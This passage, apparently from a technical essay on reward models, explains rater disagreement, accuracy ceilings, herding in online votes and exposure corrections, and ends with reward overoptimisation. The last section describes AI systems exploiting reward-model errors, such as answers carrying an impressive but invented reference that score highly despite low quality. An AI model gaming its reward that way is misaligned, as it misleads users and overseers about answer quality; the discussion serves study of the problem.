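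Raters can also share biases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that longer answers look more helpful and that people sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that wording and order also affect judgements. In one classic result, people chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate.

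Some of these biases make votes easier to predict. Suppose one rater in five always picks the longer of two answers, and the rest are evenly split on the merits. The longer answer then gets 60% of the votes, and a reward model that measured only length would predict 60% of the votes correctly.

A bias towards whichever answer comes first lowers a reward model's best possible accuracy if the order is random, because the model scores each answer without knowing its position. If one rater in five always picks the first answer, a pair that would have split 90–10 splits 82–18 on average, and the best possible accuracy on that pair falls from 90% to 82%. Shared biases that the model can learn have the opposite effect, so high accuracy can mean that it has learned the raters' flaws.

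### The ceiling that disagreement sets

A reward model can't predict every vote even from careful and unbiased raters, because they disagree. Let p be the share of raters who would prefer output A to output B. A model that predicts A is right with probability p, and one that predicts B is right with probability 1 − p. It does best by always predicting whichever output most raters prefer, so the ceiling is:

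best accuracy on one new vote = average of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) expresses the same limit as the lowest possible error rate, which is the average of min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose raters split 90–10 on 40% of the pairs and 60–40 on the rest. Even a reward model that estimated every one of these shares exactly could correctly predict at most 72% of individual votes (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72).

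This ceiling applies to the vote of one randomly chosen rater. Predicting what most of a group will prefer is easier, because individual differences partly cancel out:

| What the model has to predict | Pairs split 90–10 | Pairs split 60–40 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's vote | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| The majority of 5 raters | 99% | 68% | 81% |
| The majority of 25 raters | 100% | 85% | 91% |
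| The majority of 101 raters | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The model makes the same predictions in every row. Its score rises from 72% to 99% only because the labels become less noisy. A ceiling therefore means little unless we also state what the model has to predict.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. In the example, two randomly chosen raters agree on 64% of the pairs, while the best model matches a rater's vote 72% of the time. The model does better because it can always predict the majority's choice, while a randomly chosen rater is sometimes in the minority.

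The same 64% agreement rate is consistent with a range of ceilings. The ceiling would be 64% if raters were unanimous on 28% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 76% if they split about 76–24 on every pair. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly chosen pairs, which by the same reasoning implies a ceiling between about 80% and 89%. Language models acting as raters agreed with the people about as often, and in one case 90% of the time.

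A survey experiment in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how a model can match people better than they match each other. The researchers ranked 21 questions by how much the answers differed with ideology, then split the respondents into random halves and repeated the ranking in each. The two halves' rankings had a correlation of only 0.35. The prediction of a language model trained on earlier answers had a higher average correlation with a half's ranking, 0.47, because it contained no sampling error of its own. A perfect prediction would have reached about 0.59 (√0.35), so the model was still below its ceiling.

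### Why small panels make the ceiling look too high

In practice, researchers don't know the true value of p for each pair, so they estimate it from a few votes. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did this for graphic design in *TASTE*. Two groups of five professional designers compared images that four AI models had made from the same prompts, without knowing which model had made each image. Between them, the groups judged nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, for a total of 4,320 pairs.

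All five designers agreed on 17.3% of the pairs. They split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. A randomly chosen designer is therefore on the majority side with an average probability of

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 ≈ 0.741

Zhu and colleagues treat this as the highest accuracy that a model imitating a single designer can reach. But the calculation includes each designer's own vote in the majority she is compared with, which overstates agreement.

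Five raters who choose by tossing fair coins show how large the error can be. They agree unanimously on 6.25% of pairs, split 4–1 on 31.25% and split 3–2 on 62.5%. The same formula gives an apparent ceiling of about 0.69, although nobody can expect to predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time. The paper gives 0.625 as the average for random raters, but that is the share of 3–2 splits. The designers' 0.741 should therefore be compared with 0.69 rather than 0.5.

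Larger panels reduce this bias slowly. The apparent ceiling for coin-tossers is 0.75 with three raters, 0.58 with 25 and 0.54 with 101. Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias is never in the opposite direction. On average, a few votes per pair give too low an estimate of the lowest possible error, and so too high an estimate of the ceiling. The bias is largest for pairs that split raters almost evenly and shrinks quickly when most raters agree.

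One correction is to divide the raters into two groups, predict each answer from one group's votes, and score the predictions on the other's. Coin-tossers then score 50%, as they should, because one group's tosses contain no information about the other's. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) splits raters this way so that chance variation in the same votes can't affect both the estimate and the test. Studies of average ratings use a similar method. For example, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) repeatedly splits 25 image raters into groups of 12 and 13 and measures how closely the groups' averages match.

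With only five designers, the nearest equivalent is to predict each one's vote from the majority of the other four and count a 2–2 tie as half right. When all five agree, every prediction is right. When they split 4–1, the predictions are right for the four in the majority and wrong for the fifth, so the score is 0.8. When they split 3–2, the predictions are half right for the three in the majority, because the other four votes are tied, and wrong for the other two, so the score is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The average score is about 0.60 for the designers and would be exactly 0.50 if they voted by coin toss.

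This figure is too low, because four designers don't reliably show what designers in general would prefer. In the earlier example, where the true ceiling is 72%, five raters per pair would give an apparent ceiling of 78%, while predicting from a separate group of five would give 68%. The designers' true ceiling for a single vote is therefore probably between 60% and 74%.

Existing models did poorly on the same images. The best was a reward model trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated pictures, and it agreed with the majority of designers on 54% of the pairs. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' own votes reached 61%.

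Disagreement among the designers doesn't fully explain these scores. The small model was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed. Some of that agreement happened by chance, but five people choosing at random would all agree on about 6% of pairs, and the designers all agreed on 17%. A better model should therefore be able to score well above 65% on these pairs.

### How much the ceiling varies

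The ceiling on accuracy depends on what is being judged. Zhu and colleagues applied their majority measure to other rankings, also with five raters and four items at a time, and got 0.74 for types of sushi, 0.76 for films and 0.79 for photographic AI images. These figures all have the same upward bias, but they suggest that designers agree about graphic design roughly as much as people agree about food and films.

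How raters are asked for their judgments also matters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the look of items by comparing pairs and by scoring each item alone. The correlation between an expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons, and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Some experts scored far more harshly than others, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65. Comparisons reduce this problem, because being harsh on both items doesn't change which one an expert prefers. But experts still differed in how often they called ties. Some never did, and one did for about a quarter of the pairs.

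Researchers who ignore the ceiling can mistake noise for a real effect. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared the preferences of people who heard responses with those of people who read the same responses as text. The two groups preferred the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts. In further tests, however, two random halves of the people who read the text also agreed only about 54% of the time. Panels this small could not have shown much more agreement even if speech had no effect on people's preferences.

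With very few raters, researchers may be unable to tell whether a model has reached its ceiling. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, each labeled for emotion by about 3.4 people on average. With seven categories of emotion, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. A widely used classifier had an error of 39%, so it could not improve if the highest estimate is right, but a third of its errors were avoidable if the lowest is. After a cautious allowance for careless labels, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

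### Careless errors and differing tastes

Whether an error is unavoidable also depends on why raters disagree. Suppose a pair splits 60–40 in favor of A. Each rater might choose A with a probability of 60%, in which case no information about the rater would help a model predict her vote, and it could expect to be right at most 60% of the time. But the same split would occur if 60% of raters always chose A and the others always chose B. A model could then predict every vote if it knew which group each rater belonged to, and would be limited to 60% only if it lacked that information.

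There is a third possibility, which is that many raters have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single votes from anonymous raters can't distinguish these explanations, however many votes a developer collects. Letting raters say that they have no preference reveals the forced choices. Asking the same people twice reveals stable tastes, because their effect is the difference between two rates:

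how often two different raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with herself

When raters split 50–50 on a pair, two different raters disagree half the time. If each rater has a fixed preference, raters never contradict themselves, so the rate of disagreement between raters is 50 percentage points higher than the rate of self-contradiction. If every rater is guessing, raters also contradict themselves half the time, and the difference is zero. The method assumes that raters don't just repeat a first answer they remember.

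A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that raters often contradict themselves. Ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

If a rater picks her usual favourite with the same probability each time, 68% consistency implies a probability of about 80%. Even a model that always predicted each rater's usual favourite would get about one vote in five wrong. The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons, which raises the highest accuracy a model could reach but leaves out the close calls.

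Ghafouri and colleagues show that inconsistent raters can also change the overall ratings. They removed the least consistent raters from two existing collections of human ratings of AI behaviour. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so chance may explain part of the 18.6%.

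Raters can each be consistent and still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Even if each rater scored the same response the same way every time, their scores would differ from one another's. That disagreement would look like a difference in taste, although a vague instruction caused it.

Discarding disagreements makes sense when they signal mistakes. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers trained a language model on the scores that two AI judges gave to answers to health questions. When they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the trained model scored 0.347 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.338 when it learned from the better judge alone. With human raters, the same rule would also discard answers that people disagree on because their tastes differ.

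Zhu and colleagues argue that their designers do not form camps. They looked for cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles occurred for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. They conclude that the designers share a weak common order, plus noise. But camps can exist without producing cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the majority preference always matches the three's ranking, so no cycle appears.

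### What one score per output loses

Cycles matter because a reward model gives each output a single score. Suppose raters form three equal camps, which rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. In the Bradley–Terry model, each preference requires a score difference of about 0.69, for a total of 2.08 around the cycle. But score differences around a cycle always add to zero, so no set of scores can fit all three preferences, as Dong and colleagues show.

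Such a cycle lowers the best accuracy a ranking can reach. Any ranking of the three answers gets at least one majority wrong, so it predicts at most (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or about 56%, of the votes. A model that could judge each pair separately would get 67% right. Zhu and colleagues' model reached 61% by examining both images together, while versions that scored each image alone reached about 58%. Cycles may not explain the difference, because seeing both images could also make their differences easier to detect.

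A single score also doesn't show how much raters disagree about an output, just as a song's mean star rating doesn't show how much listeners disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements from 25 people on each example in a set of responses to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even when overall quality was similar. Some of this drop is expected, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the raters disagree.

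*Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that methods designed for diverse preferences can have the same problem. If a prompt has several acceptable answers and the method ends up selecting one as the target, the AI system never learns that the others were acceptable.

Developers can recover some of the lost information by collecting more detailed labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their method learns from the data how far apart two outputs' scores must be to count as each level of preference. On new pairs, the predicted strength was within one level of the rater's label about 85% of the time, though this is a lenient test.

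Other reward models estimate a spread as well as an average. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study, raters' opinions of an output follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s:

chance that a rater prefers A = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so pairwise votes alone don't determine how large the spread is. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels for individual outputs, one for whether the output is above a low standard and one for whether it is above a high standard.

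Suppose the low standard, "acceptable", is at 0 and the high standard, "good", is at 1. If 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. Raters comparing the two answers would split evenly, but the second is more divisive. A developer who wants to avoid giving people answers they dislike could choose the first.

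Estimating the spread does not raise the maximum accuracy on single votes, because the formula always gives the output with the higher mean a higher probability of winning. It could still help a model learn those means, and Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four sets of preference data in which raters often disagreed. However, their extra labels came from another reward model or from scores by AI or human judges, rather than from many people's opinions of each answer, so the estimated spread may partly reflect variation in those scores instead of disagreement between people.

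### Reward models that disagree with each other

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still favour different outputs. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 40% of them.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in ten leading open reward models with similar aims. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' rankings were all positively correlated but differed widely. Of two models from the same developer, one scored "love" highest and the other "freedom". The lowest-scoring entries were mostly words for violence and insults in the first model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the second.

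Both models also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalise the words themselves because these words appear too often in the rejected answers in the training data.

Reward models built on the same language model tended to rank words more alike, but the ten models also differed in their training data, so this comparison can't identify the cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the language model was responsible by training new reward models on different language models while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The differences in values remained, and the researchers traced them to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words before any training on raters' votes. More careful raters would not remove this kind of bias unless their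 votes covered the outputs on which the language models differ.

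## Reward models trained on votes, likes and citations

Paying raters to judge independently is expensive, and the public has already reacted to work on many subjects for free. Readers of r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to a prompt, have voted on a large share of its more than one million stories. Scientists express a kind of approval whenever they cite a paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that such reactions are cheap to collect on a large scale and show what a community values, which one annotator's preferences cannot. The people who react also tend to care about the subject. A paid rater judging an answer about baking may never have made bread, while someone who votes on it online was probably already reading about baking.

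But these people often see how others have voted, and they can only vote on what they come across. Luck may therefore limit reward models trained on public reactions as it limits film studios, although that argument fails for models trained on private ratings.

### How exposure enters a label

Suppose 1,000 people see comment A and 5% upvote it, so it gets 50 votes, while 200 people see comment B and 10% upvote it, so it gets 20. A developer who labels the comment with more votes as "preferred" will choose A, even though people who saw B were twice as likely to upvote it.

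The number of votes is the number of viewers multiplied by the liking rate. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and *OmniTrend* (2026), a system for forecasting the popularity of social media posts, uses this form:

log(1 + votes) = appeal + exposure

In the example, A's fivefold lead in viewers adds 1.61 to its advantage over B, and B's twofold lead in liking subtracts 0.69, which leaves A ahead by 0.92. The vote total doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because 50 votes could equally have come from 500 people if 10% of them liked the item.

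A developer who knows the number of viewers can divide by it, but the resulting rate may be inaccurate. B's rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points because only 200 people viewed the comment. Those viewers may also have been the author's followers, in which case 10% overstates how much a wider audience would like it.

Differences in exposure do more damage to a reward model when the text predicts them. Suppose that readers prefer the funnier of two comments 70% of the time, and that luck reverses one label in five regardless of what the comments say. The funnier comment then wins 62% of the labels (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model can still learn that readers like humour, although even a perfect judge of which comment readers prefer would match only 80% of the labels. Now suppose that short comments get more exposure, and so more votes, because people finish writing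 them sooner and post them first. The model will then learn that short comments are better, and more data of the same kind will reinforce that error.

### What one random vote does

Visible votes can also change how people vote on what they have seen. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a news site where readers vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly chose some of 101,281 new comments and gave each a single vote. According to the Wikipedia article *Social influence bias*, 4,049 got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and the rest served as controls.

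MIT News reported that a random upvote from the researchers made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. It also raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. A random downvote led to more downvotes, but other readers offset them by upvoting the comment.

The site did not sort comments by popularity, according to *Meta*, a forum post that quotes the paper, so position on the page can't explain the result. In the Music Lab, Krumme and colleagues concluded that download counts changed only which songs people played. In the comment experiment, the visible score seems to have changed people's judgments as well. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they found little evidence that the random votes attracted a different kind of voter, but that the same groups of people did change how often they chose an upvote.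 An upvote takes only one click, so people may follow the crowd more readily when they vote than when they decide which songs to keep.

The researchers found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but did not detect any in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. If a developer pools votes from many subjects, herding may therefore have affected some labels more than others.

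Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. The effects on average final scores differed from those in the earlier study:

| Items | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 25% higher | no lasting change |
| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
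| Reddit comments | no significant change | 37% lower |

Reddit's layout may explain why downvotes had a lasting effect there. It ranks comments by score and shows only the top 200 by default, so an early downvote can push a comment out of sight before anyone offsets the downvote with an upvote.

The results for Reddit comments are less reliable than those for posts. Each comment was equally likely to be assigned to any of the three groups, but the groups ranged from 28,952 to 35,704 comments. That difference is far too large to be chance, so something other than random assignment must have affected which comments ended up in each group. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size.

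### Votes on answers and stories

Researchers at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from Reddit votes. It contains 385,563 pairs of answers to questions in 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, about four times as many pairs as an early Anthropic dataset of individual judgements. Older answers have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later answer had the higher score, since extra time can't explain its lead. A model trained on these pairs predicts the higher-scoring answer 72–73% of the time, ranging from 65% to 80% across forums.

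The timing rule removes one bias but may introduce another. The winner in every pair is the later comment, so a model could raise its accuracy by rewarding phrases that show a comment came later, such as "As others have said". To check, a developer could train a second model to tell from the text alone which of two comments came later. If it did no better than guessing, timing could not explain the 73%.

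The rule also does not remove herding, because a later comment can get a lucky early vote too. The dataset's creators cite the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and warn that people voting independently might have preferred different comments.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied the same timing rule to stories from r/WritingPrompts. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between the scores in each pair. The higher-scoring story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Their best reward models chose the higher-scoring story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without this training. *EnGRICH* (2026) still trains and tests reward models on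 the *LitBench* data.

Fein and colleagues tested their controls by training a small model on less carefully chosen data. With 395,000 pairs and no timing rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but not the length rule, it reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. More data did not make up for the missing controls, but the test pairs followed the same rules, so these results do not show that the controls produce more accurate labels. If a model had learned from uncontrolled data to favour signs of an early story, it would score lower on a test where the later story always wins.

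A further experiment gives better evidence because it used new stories, so readers had no votes to follow. The researchers had OpenAI's models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd-workers compared these pairs, they chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. The model had therefore learned something from Reddit that also predicts what people prefer when they can't see votes.

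Still, 57% is low for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. It isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because one worker's choice is harder to predict than a total of many votes, and stories by the same AI system may be very similar. Asking similar workers to judge the original Reddit pairs, with the scores hidden, would show how much of the difference comes from public voting.

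### Plays, likes and views

*APEX* predicts the popularity of AI-generated music from sound alone. Its developers trained it on about 211,000 songs from the music generators Suno and Udio. They gave each song separate scores from 0 to 100 for plays and likes, based on its rank, with a song at the 80th percentile scoring 50. They removed songs with no plays and songs from the two weeks before the data was released, but did not otherwise adjust for a song's age or its creator's following. The predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.35 for plays and 0.42 for likes.

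The developers then tested whether these predictions could identify the song that a listener preferred in 1,259 blind comparisons on the website Music Arena. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, choosing the song with more predicted likes scored 0.518, and choosing the one with more predicted plays scored 0.557. A classifier trained on some of the listeners' choices scored 0.614 using only the popularity predictions and 0.642 with predicted ratings of musical quality added. Predicted popularity contained some information about what individual listeners preferred, but it was of little use until the developers trained a classifier on some of those listeners' choices. The songs came from different music generators, which may have made the test harder.

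APEX's developers had data on both plays and likes, so they could have trained a model on likes per play. This would only roughly measure the share of listeners who liked a song, since a fan who plays it 50 times can like it only once. If that model did better than the original in blind comparisons, much of what the original had learned to predict was probably exposure.

Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, removes some of the effect of exposure before training. For each post on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, he estimates the expected engagement from the author's follower count and the time of posting, then trains a model to predict the difference between actual and expected engagement. If accounts with 10,000 followers typically get 40 likes, 60 likes is a good result for one of them but would be a poor one for an account with a million followers. This adjustment can also remove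 some of the effect of good writing, because some people gained their followers by writing well.

Adjusting for follower counts can also remove too little of the effect of exposure. On X, predictions from a post's text had a correlation of 0.52 with its adjusted views but only 0.31 with its adjusted likes, so they explained about 27% of the variation in views and 9% in likes. People can only like posts they see, so a model trained on likes may partly learn which posts X shows them. Törnberg acknowledges that follower counts do not capture how the platform ranks posts. Because X records views, he could test this by training a model on likes per view.

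Likes and shares also reward different kinds of writing. On X, personal and friendly posts tended to get more predicted likes. Among posts without links, those with insults tended to get more predicted shares, while respectful and nuanced posts tended to get fewer. A developer who treats both actions as approval would be combining two different signals.

### Citations as a measure of good ideas

Tong and colleagues trained language models to judge research ideas from 720,341 pairs of papers on the preprint server arXiv. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and around the same time, and one had at least eight more citations than the other. Each model read both titles and abstracts and predicted which paper had more citations. The best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before this training. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when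 the order was reversed. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended.

Even when two papers match in subfield and time, one may be cited more because its authors are famous, its university promoted it, or its topic is fashionable. To control for fame, the researchers assembled 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same professor. They also assembled 245 pairs on closely related subjects to control for topic. The trained models still beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 percentage points, so neither fame nor topic explains all of the improvement.

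The researchers also compared the model's choices with peer reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. These scores are closer to private judgments than citations are, and the model's choices matched them 88.5% of the time. But the test was easy because it used only the top and bottom 10% of papers, after the researchers had removed those on which the reviewers disagreed most. Even the untrained model scored 76.8%.

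The model predicted which papers got more attention online almost as well, with 86.3% accuracy. This may be because good papers attract attention, or because the model learned what attracts attention rather than scientific merit. A better test would use pairs in which reviewers preferred one paper and the public paid more attention to the other. A model that had learned scientific merit should pick the paper the reviewers preferred.

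Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge as a reward model to train a system that proposes research ideas. Three leading language models preferred its ideas to those of the original system 81.5% of the time. Using an untrained judge as the reward model gave 73%, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also uses language models to judge the impact of generated ideas. Whether the ideas in either study are good can only be tested by carrying out the research.

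### Ways to remove exposure

Each of these projects matches items by date, subfield or number of followers. Matching works if the paired items were otherwise equally likely to be seen. But developers can match only on recorded data, and they rarely know whether a celebrity shared one of two similar posts.

Another approach is to model exposure separately. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) first estimates which posts each user saw. If a platform chose posts at random, an account that wrote 30 of every 100 posts would supply 30% of what a user saw. The model adjusts this share for how real platforms depart from random choice. The model also assumes that accounts outside the study have no important effect.

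Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, use the order in which votes arrived. They studied 120 question-and-answer communities on the StackExchange network and modelled each vote like this:

chance that a vote is an upvote = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and q is the quality of the answer. R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length and D is its position on the page. The model estimates q along with λ, ν and β, which measure how strongly the other factors affect voters. If β is 2, moving an answer from third place to first adds 2/2 − 2/4, or 0.5, to the sum. This raises a 50% chance of an upvote to about 62%, so an upvote in first place is weaker evidence of quality than one in third. The estimates of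 q can be used to compare answers as if they all had the same position and an even split of earlier votes.

In 74% to 78% of the communities, depending on the measure, the new rankings matched the tone of readers' comments better than both the sites' own rankings and those of an earlier model. The figures were similar when the benchmark was ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the agreement was weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.26. Neither benchmark measures readers' private opinions, since people who comment can see the votes and GPT-4o is not a reader of the site.

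The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both an answer's position and its votes. An author's reputation could affect both, and the model's estimate of quality would then include the effect of reputation. Liu and colleagues had no data on people who read an answer and did not vote.

A website can avoid most of these assumptions by randomising what people see. If it shows comments A and B to 500 randomly chosen visitors each, it should expect about 25 likes for A and 50 for B. The margin of error for the difference in liking rates would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect the true gap of 5. The site would also have to hide the vote counts from these visitors, because random order does not prevent herding. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings but could bore users with many uninteresting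 posts. A site can bore fewer people by randomising for only a small share of its visitors.

Developers who don't control a website can still compare its labels with judgments people make privately. They could take 400 pairs from the public data, hide the scores and ask several people to judge each pair alone. If the majority of raters agreed with the public label on 80% of pairs, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The raters should come from the same community as the voters, because a disagreement might otherwise reflect different tastes. Reddit users, for example, are more likely than the general public to be male.

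A label given by one person can also be influenced by other people's votes. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), that person can see the votes so far, and later voters can see the accepted mark.

### When public reactions are good labels

Sometimes a developer wants to predict popularity itself. A music site deciding how many servers a new song will need has to forecast plays, whatever causes them, so removing the effect of exposure from the label would make the label worse. *HotComment* (2026) treats a comment's popularity as depending on the platform and audience as well as the text, so a forecaster should include those factors in the model instead of trying to remove their effects.

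Crowds can also correct early mistakes, as readers did with the random downvotes on the news site and as van de Rijt found in most of his experiments. Sinan Aral, who worked on the random-vote study, told MIT News that crowd ratings should be kept, but that the systems should be designed around a good understanding of how people influence each other.

Herding may also be too weak to reverse many labels. In LitBench, the losing story in a pair has at most 75% of the winner's votes. Suppose the winner had a lucky early vote that raised its score by 25%, the average effect on the news site. Without that vote, it would have had 80% of its actual score and still won. However, a few stories may gain far more than the average, especially on a site that moves popular items to the top.

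These defences are weakest for a chatbot, because its user sees no votes from other people and reads the answer with full attention, however popular it might have been on Reddit. A developer who trains a chatbot on public votes therefore needs to know how often people like an answer once they have read it. Vote totals measure this only after the developer adjusts for who saw the answer and what score they saw beside it.

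## When optimised outputs change what people approve

A studio may re-edit a film that tests badly, but a reward model's scores continue to determine which answers people see next. Even a reward model that avoids the biases of public votes can become unreliable once a developer optimises against it.

Optimising a system against a reward model can go wrong in three ways. The system may find answers that the reward model overrates, while people's tastes stay the same. Its answers may change those tastes. Or it may offer less variety, which leaves people with fewer things to approve of.

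### Why the highest score is too high

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* selection. The system generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's true quality, meaning its average verdict among raters, and an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This reward model puts 75% of random pairs in the right order. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, that answer scores 3.5 on average. An answer that scores this highly is usually both good and overrated by the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) divides the score between quality and error in proportion to their variances, the same rule that applied to a small panel's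 ratings of songs.

Quality and error have equal variance here, so each accounts for half of the 3.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Selection still helps here, because the selected answer has an average quality of about 1.8, compared with 0 for a random answer. With errors like these, adding candidates always improves the selected answer, but its quality is only half its score. The result changes if the reward model badly overrates a few answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is only of average quality but always scores 10 because it contains a trick, such as an impressive but invented reference.

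| Candidates | Score without the trick | Quality without the trick | Quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the reward model will select that candidate. Quality therefore rises at first as the number of candidates grows, then falls back to that of a random answer. The trick appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so the reward model's accuracy on pairs stays at about 75%.

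### Overoptimisation from 2022 to 2026

*Overoptimisation* means pushing a reward model's score so high that true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it with language models from the GPT-3 series. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

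They measured optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the system's choice of answers has moved from the original system's. For best-of-N selection, K equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. The gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √K

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but a penalty for moving away from the original system had the same effect as stopping early. The fall also shows that not all the errors were the harmless bell-curve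 kind, since quality would then have kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. They prove that, in a simplified model of training, the greatest possible gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, log M)

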